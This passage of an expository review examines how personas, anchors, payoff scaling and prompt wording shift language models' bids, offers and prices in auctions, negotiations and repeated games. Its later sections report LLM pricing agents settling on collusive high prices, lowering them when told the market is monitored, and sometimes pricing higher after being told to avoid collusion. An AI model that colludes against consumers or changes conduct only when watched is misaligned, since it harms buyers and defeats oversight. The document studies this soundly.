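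A first-price auction would be a good test of the broader claim, because a model that works out what caution implies should bid more under the risk-averse persona, while a model that acts cautious should bid less. Zhu and colleagues do not report results for risk personas in first-price auctions, or for stronger models under any rule.

### Sellers told to take risks

A seller's attitude to risk should affect their decisions even in a second-price auction. In *Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy*, Feng, Choudhary and Shrestha (2025) had models set *reserve prices*, the lowest prices at which a seller will sell. The item sells at the second-highest bid if at least two bids reach the reserve price, and at the reserve price if only one does. If no bid reaches it, the seller earns nothing.

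Each model played 40 sellers, each with a profile that included details such as age, gender and field of study. Each seller took part in 60 auctions with one, four, seven or ten simulated buyers. The comparison group was 40 people from earlier laboratory experiments.

The researchers used two distributions of buyers' values between 0 and 100. The reported profits fit the distribution with an average of 25, in which a buyer refuses a price of p with probability (p/100)^(1/3). With one buyer, expected profit is p × (1 − (p/100)^(1/3)), which is highest at a price of 42. The best reserve price is also 42 with more buyers, because the reserve price matters only when all buyers but one value the item at less than that price, and the seller is then in the same position as with a single buyer.

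With one buyer, a seller who values the coin toss at $4 should ask for 33, and one who values it at $6 should ask for 52. A more cautious seller should therefore ask for less, which is also what everyday caution would suggest, because a lower price makes a sale more likely. The table shows the average reserve prices that the models and people chose.

| Seller | No risk instruction | Told to be risk seeking | Told to be risk averse |
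|---|---|---|---|
| People | 27.3 | not tested | not tested |
| GPT-4o | 16.1 | 81.6 | 20.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 23.4 | 41.1 | 20.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 18.2 | 63.3 | 30.8 |

All three models raised their prices when told to be risk seeking. GPT-4o's average of 82 is extreme, because with one buyer it would be the best price only for someone who valued the coin toss at about $8.70. The risk-averse instruction should have lowered prices, but only Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rose by more than two-thirds.

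The wording helps explain the high prices. In the preprint by Feng and colleagues, the prompt described risk-seeking sellers as "prioritizing higher-risk reservation prices for the potential of higher profit". This comes close to an instruction, whereas the coin-toss persona describes only an attitude. The risk-averse version called for "lower-risk" prices, which a model could have misread, though the instructions explained that no sale means no profit.

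GPT-4o's reported average profit fell from 33.0 to 5.8 per auction under the risk-seeking instruction, but 5.8 seems too low. With the buyers described, a fixed reserve price of 82 should sell the item in about 29 percent of auctions and earn about 24 per auction, while the paper reports sales in only 8 percent. In all six runs with risk instructions, the sales rate is close to the share of auctions in which the second-highest buyer would have paid the reserve price, so the simulation may have counted a sale only in those cases. High reserve prices do reduce the seller's profit here, but probably by much less than the paper reports. The reserve prices are more reliable than the profits, although the sellers saw their profits after each round and may have adjusted their reserve prices in response.

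Risk instructions moved the models' overall distribution of reserve prices further from the human one in all six runs, despite the abstract's claim that they made the models behave more like people. The researchers measure the gap with the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance, the largest difference between two cumulative distributions, where 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap. For GPT-4o, it rose from 0.41 to 0.84 under the risk-seeking instruction and to 0.42 under the risk-averse one. The abstract's claim is true on one measure. People mistakenly raised their reserve prices as the number of buyers grew, and both Claude models did so more consistently when told to seek risk. Overall, a risk persona will not necessarily make a model a better stand-in for human sellers.

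### House buyers with tastes

Personas can also give a bidder tastes. In *HARBOR* (Jiang, Xiong and Liu, 2025), three models bid against each other for a series of houses in open auctions with rising prices. Each had a budget and the goal of maximizing profit, defined as a house's true market value minus the winning bid. Personas included a retired nurse who wanted a smaller home and a graphic designer who wanted to live in the city, and each persona matched some of the houses.

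The researchers varied one bidder's persona and always gave personas to its two rivals. They measured profit as a share of what a bidder would earn by winning every house at its starting price.

| Persona of the bidder under study | Its profit | Average of all three bidders |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.6% | 27.7% |
| Different from both rivals | 31.8% | 29.2% |
| Same as one rival | 26.8% | 26.5% |
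| Same as both rivals | 25.2% | 22.0% |

Jiang and colleagues conclude that a persona distracts a bidder from profit. The first two rows are weak evidence, since the difference is under 3 percentage points and they average only five runs without giving margins of error. Average profit across the three bidders actually rose when the third one received a persona of its own, perhaps because bidders with different tastes compete less for the same houses. The lower profits in the last two rows are easier to explain, because bidders who want the same houses push up the prices.

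The profit measure also leaves out the tastes that the personas describe. If the retired nurse gets a small house for slightly more than an investor would pay, the measure counts this as a worse result, though she may be very happy with the house. Personas clearly changed the bidding, since bidders with a persona consistently gave top priority to the houses that matched it. Whether this is a mistake depends on whether the owner wants a home or a profit, and the prompts asked for both. The bidder without a persona gave priority to whichever houses came up first, which isn't careful planning either.

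A bidder's predictable tastes may also help its rivals. Another experiment used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to Jiang and colleagues' preprint. In it, a bidder earned 23.5 percent without information about its rivals' personas and 26.2 percent with it. When the bidder also had a list of expert bidding tactics, it earned 35.8 percent. No run provided the tactics without the persona information, so most of the gain may come from the tactics alone.

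### Personas and roles in a division of money

*What Do LLMs Want?* (Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026), by economists at the Federal Reserve and Stanford, compared personas with other changes to a prompt. It tested open-weight models on a version of the dictator game in which the giver keeps everything if the recipient refuses the offer. A giver who cares only about money should therefore offer nothing. Most of the models offered much more, often close to half.

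The researchers took 60 personas from a dataset of fictional Americans, such as a 54-year-old secretary from Dallas, and collected about 25,000 offers from each of seven models. For six of the models, the persona and its position in the prompt together explained less than 6 percent of the variation in offers. For example, when Mistral Small 3.1 played an accountant, it offered 45 percent and gave much the same fair-minded reasons as usual, but in the language of an experienced accountant.

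Gemma 3 was the exception, with 65 percent of the variation explained. It offered nothing without a persona and more with one, and its offers depended on details such as the character's college major. Some of the 65 percent came from the placement of the persona description rather than the character, since moving the description between the system message and the user's message changed Gemma's average offer by 18.5 percent of the pot.

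These percentages measure how much offers differed from one persona to another, not whether having any persona changed the average offer. A low figure therefore doesn't prove that personas had no effect.

Recasting the game as a currency trade had a clearer effect. A trader decides how large a discount to offer an institutional buyer, and receives the full market price if the buyer refuses. The trader again does best by offering nothing. Offers generally moved towards zero, and those from the two Llama 4 models reached it.

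Cook and colleagues conclude that changing the context steers models more reliably than personas do. This is probably right for the models and prompts they tested, but the comparison is uneven. They found the effective disguises through substantial trial and error but sampled the personas from an existing dataset, and they measured the two effects on different scales. The disguise also changes more than the wording. Someone who likes to share with another person has no obvious reason to give a financial institution a discount, so the same preferences can lead to different choices in the two versions.

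Switching a model from adviser to player is a smaller change, but it is more worrying for anyone who uses a model as an agent. When the researchers described the game in the third person and asked for advice for the giver, Mistral Small 3.1 recommended offering about 1 percent of the pot. When they asked it to play the giver itself, it offered about 44 percent. Llama 4 Scout showed almost the same difference, while Phi 4 offered slightly less as a player than it recommended as an adviser. The money and the rules were the same in both roles. A model playing with its owner's money may therefore give away nearly half of what it would have advised the owner to keep.

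### When following a persona is obedience

A convincing defence of the models in some of these experiments is that they did what their prompts asked. The prompts told the risk-seeking sellers that they favoured high-risk prices, and the sellers set high-risk prices. The house buyers pursued the houses that suited the tastes they had been given.

It works less well for the coin-toss persona, which states a preference about outcomes and leaves the model to work out which bid best serves an owner with that preference. In a second-price auction, that bid is still the item's full value. Against two rivals who bid their true values, someone who always bids 80 percent of their value loses about a tenth of their expected profit and gets no protection in return, so an owner who dislikes risk has no reason to want this.

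The word "cautious" in a persona could describe an attitude to risk, but it could also mean "bid low". A persona that describes the attitude through a choice about a coin toss is less likely to be read that way. Someone who wants the model to spend less can give it a maximum bid. A home buyer who prefers a smaller house can tell the model how much extra that is worth to them, and the model can add this amount to the market value when deciding how high to bid.

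An incidental role label, such as a job title, college major or home town, expresses no wish about how to bid or divide money. If a researcher wants to simulate how a secretary from Dallas would behave, the label is meant to change the model's behavior, and the right test is whether real secretaries behave that way. But if a company writes "you are a friendly assistant from Dallas" to set its chatbot's tone and then lets the chatbot bid, any effect on the bids is unintended. The company can check for one by running the same auctions without the label, and with several unrelated labels in its place.

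## Anchors, opening prices and units

An anchor is a number that should not affect a decision but pulls the answer towards itself. In Tversky and Kahneman's best-known demonstration, from 1974, people watched a rigged wheel stop at 10 or 65 and then estimated the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. The median estimate was 25 among those who saw 10 and 45 among those who saw 65. Valencia-Clavijo (2025), in *Anchors in the Machine*, found that numbers placed in a question mostly had a similar effect on the answers of six open-source language models, though some models' answers moved much more than others'.

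The wheel obviously gave no information about the United Nations, but the numbers in auctions and negotiations may be informative because somebody usually chose them for a reason.

### When a number is irrelevant

In a second-price auction, a reserve price works like one more rival bid, so it doesn't change a bidder's best bid. A bidder who values the item at 30 should bid 30 whether the reserve is 10 or 20, even though the higher reserve may raise the price.

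In a first-price auction, a reserve below the bidder's value does matter. Rivals who value the item at less than the reserve drop out, and the others must bid at least the reserve, so very low bids no longer win. Under the standard assumptions, with n bidders and a reserve of R, the benchmark becomes

b = (n − 1)v/n + Rⁿ/(n × vⁿ⁻¹)

For a bidder with a value of 30 and two rivals, the benchmark bid is 20 without a reserve, 20.37 with a reserve of 10 and 22.96 with a reserve of 20. A bid that rises with the reserve in this auction may therefore reflect good bidding rather than anchoring.

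An opening offer in a negotiation can also be informative. A seller who paid a lot for an item may open high because they can't afford to sell it cheaply. In Liang and Xu (2026), *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, a buyer model that knew how strong demand was negotiated a quantity and a payment with a seller model that didn't. In theory, the buyer's offers can reveal something about demand, so a seller who adjusted to an opening offer could be learning from it.

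### Splitting a prize in two

Skillman and Vernarelli (2016), in *Framing effects on bidding behavior in experimental first-price sealed-bid money auctions*, had students bid for $60 in cash. In one auction, the prize was described as $60. In three others, it was described as a "monetary prize" plus a "winner's bonus". In all four auctions, the winner received $60 minus their bid, and tied winners each received the full amount. With at least 29 rivals, theory predicts bids of about $59 to $60.

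| Prize and bonus | Average bid | Bids equal to the prize or up to $1 below it |
|---|---|---|
| $60 | $45.43 | 28% |
| $55 + $5 | $47.69 | 20% |
| $50 + $10 | $45.94 | 22% |
| $45 + $15 | $43.14 | 24% |

In the three auctions with a bonus, bids fell as the prize shrank. Many students bid almost exactly the amount labelled as the prize, as if there were no bonus. When the prize was $50, 22 percent of bids were between $49 and $50, compared with 10 percent in the other auctions.

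The best comparison is between the $55 and $45 prizes, because students saw these two auctions in random order and under the same bidding limits. Average bids differed by $4.55, which was statistically significant. The auction with no bonus should have had the highest average bid but didn't, which may be partly because it came in an earlier round with a cap on bids. The experiment therefore shows that the size of the split matters, but it doesn't show that splitting a prize lowers bids in general.

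The analysis may also understate the effect. The researchers excluded 40 of the 94 students for misunderstanding the rules. Of those, 33 had said the highest allowed bid was $50, a mistake the split itself may have caused. Some of the remaining students may have put the prize and the bonus in separate mental accounts, like the bidder in the earlier section who separates the item from the payment, and been unwilling to bid with bonus money.

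No published experiment appears to test whether an arbitrary number or a visible reserve price changes language models' bids. In the study by Feng and colleagues and in *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025), the model plays the seller and chooses the reserve. An earlier version of the paper by Shah and colleagues varied the reserve price in an eBay-style auction, but bidders couldn't see it, so it couldn't anchor their bids.

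A researcher could easily run the missing experiment by giving a model a value of 30 in a second-price auction and setting the reserve at 5 in some auctions and 25 in others. Using 5 or 25 as an arbitrary lot number instead would test whether the model reacts to any number or only to prices. The older models usually bid too low, so a high reserve might move their bids closer to 30, but this would still be anchoring.

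### Sellers told to open high

There is more evidence on negotiations. Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, had models haggle over 161 items from an online classified-ads dataset. The seller and the buyer each had a target price and didn't know the other's. GPT-4o, GPT-4, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 each played both sides, with 322 negotiations per model in each of three conditions:

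- Neither side received any instruction about anchoring.
- The prompt told the seller to use the anchoring effect by opening above its target price, without saying how far above.
- The seller received the same instruction, and the buyer received a warning. It explained the anchoring effect and the seller's plan, and suggested three responses: keep your own target in mind, make a low counteroffer, and ask the seller to justify the price.

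The researchers also tested two reasoning models, o1 and QwQ, as buyers. The table shows where the agreed price fell on average between the buyer's target (0 percent) and the seller's target (100 percent), calculated from the paper's utility scores.

| Buyer | Seller | No instruction | Seller told to anchor | Buyer also warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 73% | 99% | 94% |
| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 56% | 94% | 85% |
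| Llama 3 | Llama 3 | 41% | 85% | 71% |
| Qwen2.5 | Qwen2.5 | 69% | 97% | 83% |
| o1 | GPT-4o | 55% | 83% | 69% |
| QwQ | Qwen2.5 | 50% | 67% | 49% |

The instruction to anchor raised prices for all four ordinary models, by 26 to 44 percentage points. For an apartment with targets of $1,530 and $2,550, 26 points is about $265. Warning the buyer undid only part of the increase, from about a sixth for GPT-4o to half for Qwen2.5. The warning also included suggested tactics, so it isn't clear whether knowing about the anchor would have helped by itself.

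The abstract's claim that reasoning models are less prone to anchoring is only partly true of o1. Without a warning, the seller's instruction raised the price o1 paid about as much as it did for GPT-4o, but o1 resisted significantly better with a warning. QwQ resisted better than Qwen2.5, the model it was built from, with or without a warning, and when warned it paid no more than when the seller had no instruction. Both reasoning models paid less than their non-reasoning counterparts in every condition, so they were better bargainers even when the anchor affected them.

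The prompts gave each buyer a random mix of personality traits, such as "very timid" or "a bit creative". No trait was significantly correlated with how much the seller's anchor raised the price.

Anchoring's share of the price increase is harder to determine, because the instruction changes the seller's aims as well as its opening price, and a seller told to gain an advantage may also concede less. In one pair of apartment negotiations between GPT-4o models, the seller asked for $2,550, then $2,300, then $2,150 without the instruction, and $2,750, then $2,650, then $2,450 with it. The buyer offered $1,530 and then about $1,900 in both, so the higher opening price did not raise its counteroffers. The buyer accepted a higher final offer from the instructed seller, after that seller had mentioned that the price might include utilities.

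The warned condition helps test whether buyers pay more because they treat a high opening price as evidence of the seller's costs. Warned buyers are told that the opening price is above the seller's target, so they have little reason to treat it that way. Most still paid more than they did when the seller had no instruction. The seller's slower concessions could also explain this, so a better test would use a scripted seller whose later offers are the same after a high or a low opening price.

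These deals also can't be compared with a correct price, because the prompt never gave the most the item was worth to the buyer. It gave buyers the price they would like to pay and allowed them to pay more if the item was really good or came with perks. The experiment can therefore show that the buyer's owner pays more, but not that any particular deal was a mistake.

GPT-4o buyers paid more when the seller anchored but rated their satisfaction slightly higher, so asking the model whether it got a good deal wouldn't reveal that it had paid more. Takenami and colleagues suggest that the buyers were more satisfied because bargaining a seller down from a high price seems like a success.

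### Opening at $520 or $550

Aghazada and colleagues (2026) varied the opening price in *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators*. Three older Gemini models tried to buy a camera from a seller model that opened at $520 or $550. In another condition, the buyer made the first offer.

| Buyer | Average price, seller opens at $520 | Average price, seller opens at $550 | Average price, buyer opens |
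|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $432.10 | $444.60 | $422.60 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | $455.40 | $470.20 | $434.70 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | $476.00 | $481.40 | $485.60 |

The higher opening price raised the average deal by $5 to $15. Oh and colleagues call this anchoring. They also report an advantage for buyers who make the first offer, though Gemini 1.5 Flash paid the most when it went first. The paper gives no margins of error for these prices, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

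A sensible buyer could produce the same pattern. Suppose sellers usually open 25 percent above the lowest price they would accept. An opening price of $520 then suggests a minimum of $416, and $550 suggests $440. A buyer who infers the minimum and offers exactly that pays $24 more in the second case, a larger increase than any in the table. The seller is also a language model, and its opening price may influence how far it will come down.

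The researchers could separate anchoring from inference by telling both sides that the opening price was drawn at random, as the wheel's number was in the 1974 experiment. If the seller's later offers stayed the same, a buyer who still paid more after a higher draw would be anchoring.

### Multiplying every payoff

A change of units is a cleaner test because it gives the participant no information about costs, quality or rivals. Multiplying every payoff in a game by ten also leaves the ranking of outcomes and every best response the same. Han and colleagues used this scaling to test five commercial models in a prisoner's dilemma.

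Each model played ten-round games against a copy of itself and had to keep its total penalty low. In each round, both players received a penalty of 2 if they both cooperated and 6 if they both defected. If only one defected, that player received 0 and the other received 10. The experiment multiplied these penalties by ten different numbers, from 0.01 to 1,000, and used prompts in English, French, Vietnamese, Chinese and Arabic. The prompts told each player that it was either cooperative or selfish. There were 10,000 games in total. The table shows how often the models cooperated at four of the ten scales, and the gap between the highest and lowest rates across all ten.

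| Model | × 0.1 | × 1 | × 10 | × 100 | Gap across all ten scales |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37.9% | 45.2% | 43.5% | 40.7% | 8.1 points |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 54.0% | 57.6% | 63.3% | 66.3% | 24.3 points |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 69.4% | 77.4% | 75.4% | 73.4% | 19.0 points |
| Qwen3 235B | 49.4% | 41.6% | 42.2% | 39.9% | 9.5 points |
| Grok 4.20 | 44.0% | 80.9% | 87.7% | 65.4% | 63.6 points |

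Even if scale had no effect, the highest and lowest of ten averages would differ by chance. But when the researchers shuffled the scale labels 2,000 times, gaps this large almost never appeared for any of the models.

Multiplying the original penalties by ten had a fairly small effect. GPT-5.4 Nano's cooperation rate rose by 5.7 percentage points and Grok's by 6.8, while the other three models' rates changed by 2 points or less. Those smaller changes may be noise, since rates differed by up to 3.8 points when part of the Gemini experiment was repeated. Fractional penalties produced the largest changes. Grok cooperated 81 percent of the time with the original penalties and 27 percent with the smallest ones, which were 0.02, 0.06 and 0.1.

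Averaging over languages also hides some of the effect. With the tenfold increase, Grok's cooperation rose from 80 to 100 percent in French but fell from 84 to 70 percent in Arabic. Across all ten scales, the gap ranged from 8 points for Qwen in French to 86 points for Grok in English.

Larger penalties could also mean higher stakes, which might give a player a legitimate reason to change its behaviour. Suppose a player dislikes betraying a partner as much as it dislikes a penalty of 3. Defecting against a cooperator lowers its penalty by 2 at the original scale, which is too little to justify the betrayal, but by 20 after a tenfold increase, which is enough. Such a player would cooperate less as the penalties grew. Qwen's results roughly fit this pattern, but GPT and Grok moved in the opposite direction. Grok's cooperation also fell sharply at a multiplier of 100 and returned to 87 percent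 at 1,000, which looks more like a reaction to particular numbers than to the size of the stakes.

The number of decimal places is probably not the cause, at least for Gemini. Writing the same penalties with three decimal places instead of two changed its cooperation by about 1 point. Raising the penalties from one-tenth of the original scale to the original scale, with the format held constant, changed cooperation by 9.6 points.

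The scale also changed the personas' effect. At the two smallest scales, where no penalty was above 1, all five models cooperated more when told they were selfish than when told they were cooperative. Claude and Gemini did the reverse at larger scales, but Qwen and Grok cooperated more under the selfish persona at every scale. The game is set in a criminal interrogation, and the researchers suggest that Qwen and Grok may have taken "cooperative" to mean helping the police. That doesn't explain why the personas' effect on Claude and Gemini depended on the scale.

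These results come from one game, so they don't show that bids would change in the same way. The equivalent auction test would quote the same values in dollars or cents, which also keeps the stakes fixed. The correct bid in cents is 100 times the correct bid in dollars in both first-price and second-price auctions. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024) came close to this test by running first-price auctions with values of 1, 3.2 and 10. But its main results divide every bid by the bidder's value and combine the three scales, which assumes that scale makes no difference.

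## Cover stories and stray phrases where no strategy is dominant

In a single second-price auction, a phrase that moves a bid away from the bidder's value can only hurt the bidder or make no difference. In many other markets, no strategy is best regardless of what others do. Two sellers who set prices every week, or two firms that bid for the same advertising space every day, can reasonably settle on high prices or low ones, depending on what each expects the other to do. In these markets, a phrase in the prompt can change a model's choices without causing a mistake.

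### Why wording has more room in repeated games

An *equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. Defecting is dominant in a prisoner's dilemma played once, so the only equilibrium is for both players to defect, whatever the wording. If a cover story makes a model cooperate, the model has either made a mistake or taken into account something besides its own payoff.

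Other games have several equilibria even when played once. In a pure coordination game, two players win if they choose the same option, and it doesn't matter which. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 1,535 high-stakes scenarios for language models, includes 180 such games. Models with no way to communicate matched 85 percent of the time, versus the 50 percent expected from guessing, partly because they tended to pick the option listed first. When the researchers shuffled the options, the success rate fell by 10.5 percentage points. Picking the first option is a sensible way to coordinate if the other player sees the same list, so the order of the options helps determine which equilibrium the models reach.

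Repetition creates many more equilibria. Take two sellers whose product costs 1 to make. If a seller charges p and its rival charges q, the seller's sales in each period are

100 × e^((2 − p)/0.25) ÷ (e^((2 − p)/0.25) + e^((2 − q)/0.25) + 1)

Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer used this market in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*. The table shows what a seller earns in one period at three pairs of prices.

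| Seller's price | Rival's price | Seller's profit |
|---|---|---|
| 1.47 | 1.47 | 22.3 |
| 1.92 | 1.92 | 33.8 |
| 1.66 | 1.92 | 41.2 |

The first row is the competitive benchmark, the equilibrium if the market runs only once. The second is the monopoly benchmark, the price that a single owner of both firms would choose. The third shows the incentive to undercut, since a firm whose rival charges 1.92 earns the most by charging 1.66.

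Suppose each seller charges 1.92 until somebody undercuts and then charges 1.47 forever. Undercutting earns an extra 7.4 once and loses 11.5 in every later period. If a seller values a unit of profit in the next period at δ today, the later losses are worth 11.5 × δ/(1 − δ), which is more than 7.4 when δ is above about 0.39. So even a fairly impatient seller can rationally keep its price at 1.92. Charging 1.47 in every period is also an equilibrium, and so are many patterns in between. Economists call the general result the folk theorem. It requires that the sellers don't know when the market will end, since otherwise they would compete in the last period, then in the one before it, and so on back to the start.

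### Two prompts for the same market

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had two copies of GPT-4 set prices in this market for 300 periods, in experiments from December 2023 and January 2024. They gave each copy up to 100 periods of past prices and its own sales and profits, along with its own earlier notes. They didn't tell it the demand formula or how long the market would run, and it could communicate with the other seller only through prices.

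Every prompt said that the top priority was to maximise the user's profit in the long run and encouraged the model to explore many pricing strategies. The two versions then differed:

- The *profit prompt* repeated the goal and added "you should not take actions which undermine profitability".
- The *undercutting prompt* suggested trying risky or aggressive options to gather data, and reminded the model that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold". It also told the model to settle on a strategy only once it was confident that no other would earn more.

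Neither prompt mentions collusion, retaliation or cooperation with the rival. There were 21 runs with each prompt. Over the last 50 periods, the undercutting prompt led to an average price of 1.69 and a profit of 28.6 per seller, each about halfway between the competitive and monopoly benchmarks. The profit prompt led to significantly higher prices, sometimes above the monopoly price, and profits close to the monopoly level.

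The reminder about sales gave the models no new information. When the researchers asked fresh copies whether undercutting a competitor usually increases sales, the copies said yes 20 times out of 20 with each prompt. But the two prompts differ in several phrases, so the experiment doesn't establish which phrase mattered.

The models' notes suggest that the profit prompt increased their concern about price wars. To test whether this concern affects prices, Fish and colleagues reset the runs to an early period and replaced a model's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars. The next price rose by 0.039 on average, whereas a sentence about undercutting lowered it by 0.038. Both replacements also erased the model's other notes, but the erasure alone can't explain the results because the prices moved in opposite directions. Both changes are small next to the gap of 0.45 between the two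 benchmarks, but they cover only a single period.

### Selecting an equilibrium or failing to compete

High prices can be rational in this market, but these models were playing an equilibrium only if their rivals would have punished undercutting hard enough to make it unprofitable.

The measured punishment was mild. With the profit prompt, a seller whose rival cut its price by 10 cents lowered its own next price by about 1 cent. If the rival kept its price low, the reduction would grow to about 2 cents. If that were the whole response, a seller that moved from 1.92 to 1.70 and stayed there would earn about 39 per period instead of 34. The estimate comes from ordinary price changes late in the runs, so a large cut might provoke a harsher reaction. Still, the models may have kept prices high partly because they were slow to find the higher profits available from undercutting.

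When one seller had the profit prompt and the other had the undercutting prompt, the seller with the profit prompt charged more and earned less. It would have done well against a copy of itself but lost business to a more aggressive rival. Whether the phrase helps the owner therefore depends on which prompt the competitor uses.

In theory, patience should also matter. The researchers tried a version of the undercutting prompt that asked for profits over many periods but favored earlier ones. The average price was 1.685, almost the same as before. This may not be an error, because the prompt didn't specify how much less a later profit was worth, and high prices remain rational unless the discount is steep. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a clear effect from giving models different time horizons. Two patient sellers based on the open model DeepSeek-R1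 charged 22 percent more than the competitive price, while two short-sighted ones charged about the competitive price. When one seller was patient and the other short-sighted, they charged about 10 percent more than the competitive price. These models were responding to the owner's objective, as a good agent should.

### A repeated first-price auction

Fish and colleagues also had two copies of GPT-4 bid against each other in 300 first-price auctions in a row. Both bidders had the same fixed value for the item. After each auction, each bidder was told whether it had won and how much it would have needed to bid to win.

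The benchmark of (n − 1)/n times the bidder's value assumes that each bidder's value is drawn at random and hidden from rivals, so it doesn't apply here. If both bidders value the item at 30 and one bids 25, the other does best to bid a cent more. The same holds at every price below 30, so in a single auction both bid about 30 and earn almost nothing. In a repeated auction, they can both bid 20, win half the time each, and average a profit of 5. A bidder who bid slightly above 20 would earn about 10 once. If the rival then bid 30 in every later auction, the higher bid would be worthwhile only for a bidder who values profit in the next auction less than half as much as profit today.

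The prompts for these auctions differed only in one reminder. One prompt included the reminder that "lower bids will lead to lower payments and thus higher profits (when you win)", and the other that "higher bids will make you more likely to win the auction". Anyone who understands a first-price auction already knows both.

| Reminder | Bids | Profit per bidder, as a share of value | Average winning bid, as a share of value |
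|---|---|---|---|
| Lower bids mean lower payments | Often well below value | 11.5% | 77% |
| Higher bids win more often | About equal to value | 0.6% | 99% |

The last column follows from the two bidders' profits, which add up to the value minus the winning bid. For an item worth $30 to both, the seller would receive about $23 with the first reminder and almost $30 with the second.

This comparison is cleaner than the one between the pricing prompts because so little else changed, but it has only 12 runs per prompt. Both bidders always read the same reminder, so the experiment can't show whether a bidder reminded about payments would do well against one reminded about winning. Fish and colleagues ran it in March 2024, on a model that is now far behind the best ones.

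### The same prompts in newer models

In February 2026 Fish and colleagues repeated the pricing experiment with GPT-5.2, a much more capable model, at a high reasoning setting. With the profit prompt, its average price was 1.79, still well above the competitive benchmark, and its profit was a little less than halfway from the competitive to the monopoly level. The researchers didn't test the undercutting prompt, so we can't tell from this result whether the phrases still make a difference.

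Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, made that comparison with a different model, DeepSeek-V3.1, again with 21 runs per prompt. The profit prompt still led to significantly higher prices and profits, but the whole range was lower. In the seven runs per prompt that used the original currency scale, the average price was 1.73 with the profit prompt and 1.40 with the undercutting prompt.

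The second figure is below the competitive benchmark of 1.47. Two sellers who both charge 1.40 earn about 19 each, compared with 22.3 at the benchmark, and either could earn more that period by raising its price. For this model, then, the undercutting prompt made the sellers compete harder than was good for their owners.

The price difference between the prompts also appeared with DeepSeek-V3.1, but the retaliation pattern that partly explained it in GPT-4 was reversed. DeepSeek-V3.1 responded more to its rival's last price with the undercutting prompt than with the profit prompt.

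Garra then added a warning that the market was being monitored. The average price fell from 1.73 to 1.58 with the profit prompt and rose from 1.40 to 1.45 with the undercutting prompt. The remaining gap of 13 cents was not statistically significant, but with seven runs per prompt, the test could easily have missed a real difference of that size. Deducting damages from the profits of sellers who overcharged lowered the price under the profit prompt further, to 1.51. Nobody told the models about the deductions, so this drop was a response to changed payoffs rather than to wording.

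### Telling models not to collude

An owner worried about high prices might tell the model to avoid collusion. Keppo and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini sellers this instruction, without explaining how to follow it, and ran each condition five times.

| Sellers | Average price without the instruction | Average price with it |
|---|---|---|
| Both patient | 2.31 | 1.04 |
| Both short-sighted | 1.05 | 1.03 |
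| One patient, one short-sighted | 2.00 | 1.05 |
| One with less market data | 2.09 | 1.44 |

The instruction lowered patient sellers' prices from 57 percent above the competitive price of about 1.47 to 29 percent below it. At 1.04, they charged barely more than the cost of production. If demand was the same as in Fish and colleagues' market, as the matching competitive price suggests, each seller earned about 2 per period, compared with 22 under ordinary competition. Consumers would welcome the lower prices, but the sellers' owners had asked only for an end to collusion.

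The price of 2.31 is so far above the monopoly price that, with the same demand formula, it would earn each seller about 24, hardly more than competing would. GPT-5-mini seems to have gone too far both when raising prices and when cutting them. The short-sighted sellers priced near cost even without the instruction, so the model already tended to undercut too far.

The overshoot may happen because "avoid collusion" prohibits a behavior without specifying an alternative. A model that doesn't know the demand formula can't calculate the competitive price, and a price near cost is least likely to look collusive. An owner could instead tell the model to set the price that would earn the most in the current period if the rival repeated its last price. If both sellers followed this rule accurately, they would end up at the competitive price. Keppo and colleagues did not test such an instruction.

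*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) reports the opposite result. In a market with the same two benchmarks, a prompt to maximise profit led to an average price of 1.67. When the prompt also said to avoid collusion, the average rose to 1.90, close to the monopoly price. Adding Wikipedia's definition of a cartel raised it to 2.07.

But these sellers' profits fell, so they weren't running a successful cartel. On a scale where competition scores 0 and monopoly scores 1, profits went from 0.44 to 0.19 with the instruction and to 0.01 with the definition. Two sellers who steadily charged 1.90 would score almost 1, so prices must have differed widely between sellers, periods or runs. Prices moved in opposite directions in the two studies, but the instruction reduced the owners' profits in both. An owner who adds it should check the resulting prices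 rather than assume that the model will compete normally.

Giving up some profit to follow the instruction is not an error, because the instruction comes from the owner. The problems are that the model gives up so much profit and that, in one of the studies, prices rose anyway.

### Business meetings and friends

A cover story gives the decision a setting and characters. Nunzio Lorè and Babak Heydari told three older models that they were either at a business meeting between chief executives or in a conversation between friends who wanted to reach a compromise. The models then chose whether to cooperate in one of four games, 300 times for each combination of model, game and story. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues reconstructed the cooperation rates from the published charts. Each cell in the table gives the rate in the business story, then the rate in the friends story.

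| Game | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | LLaMa-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 9% → 32% | 0% → 99% | 3% → 91% |
| Snowdrift | 13% → 34% | 0% → 99% | 14% → 93% |
| Stag hunt | 17% → 34% | 82% → 100% | 57% → 100% |
| Prisoner's delight | 19% → 43% | 100% → 100% | 86% → 100% |

On average, the friends story raised cooperation by 44 percentage points. GPT-3.5 would rank as the steadiest of the three models on the invariance score described earlier, yet it usually defected in the prisoner's delight, where cooperating yields a higher payoff whatever the other player does.

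Changing the story changed GPT-4's cooperation by 18 percentage points in the stag hunt and by 99 in the prisoner's dilemma. Equilibrium selection can't explain this pattern. A story could affect which equilibrium players choose in the stag hunt, where each player does best by matching the other, so mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria. But the story should not matter in the prisoner's dilemma, where defecting is dominant.

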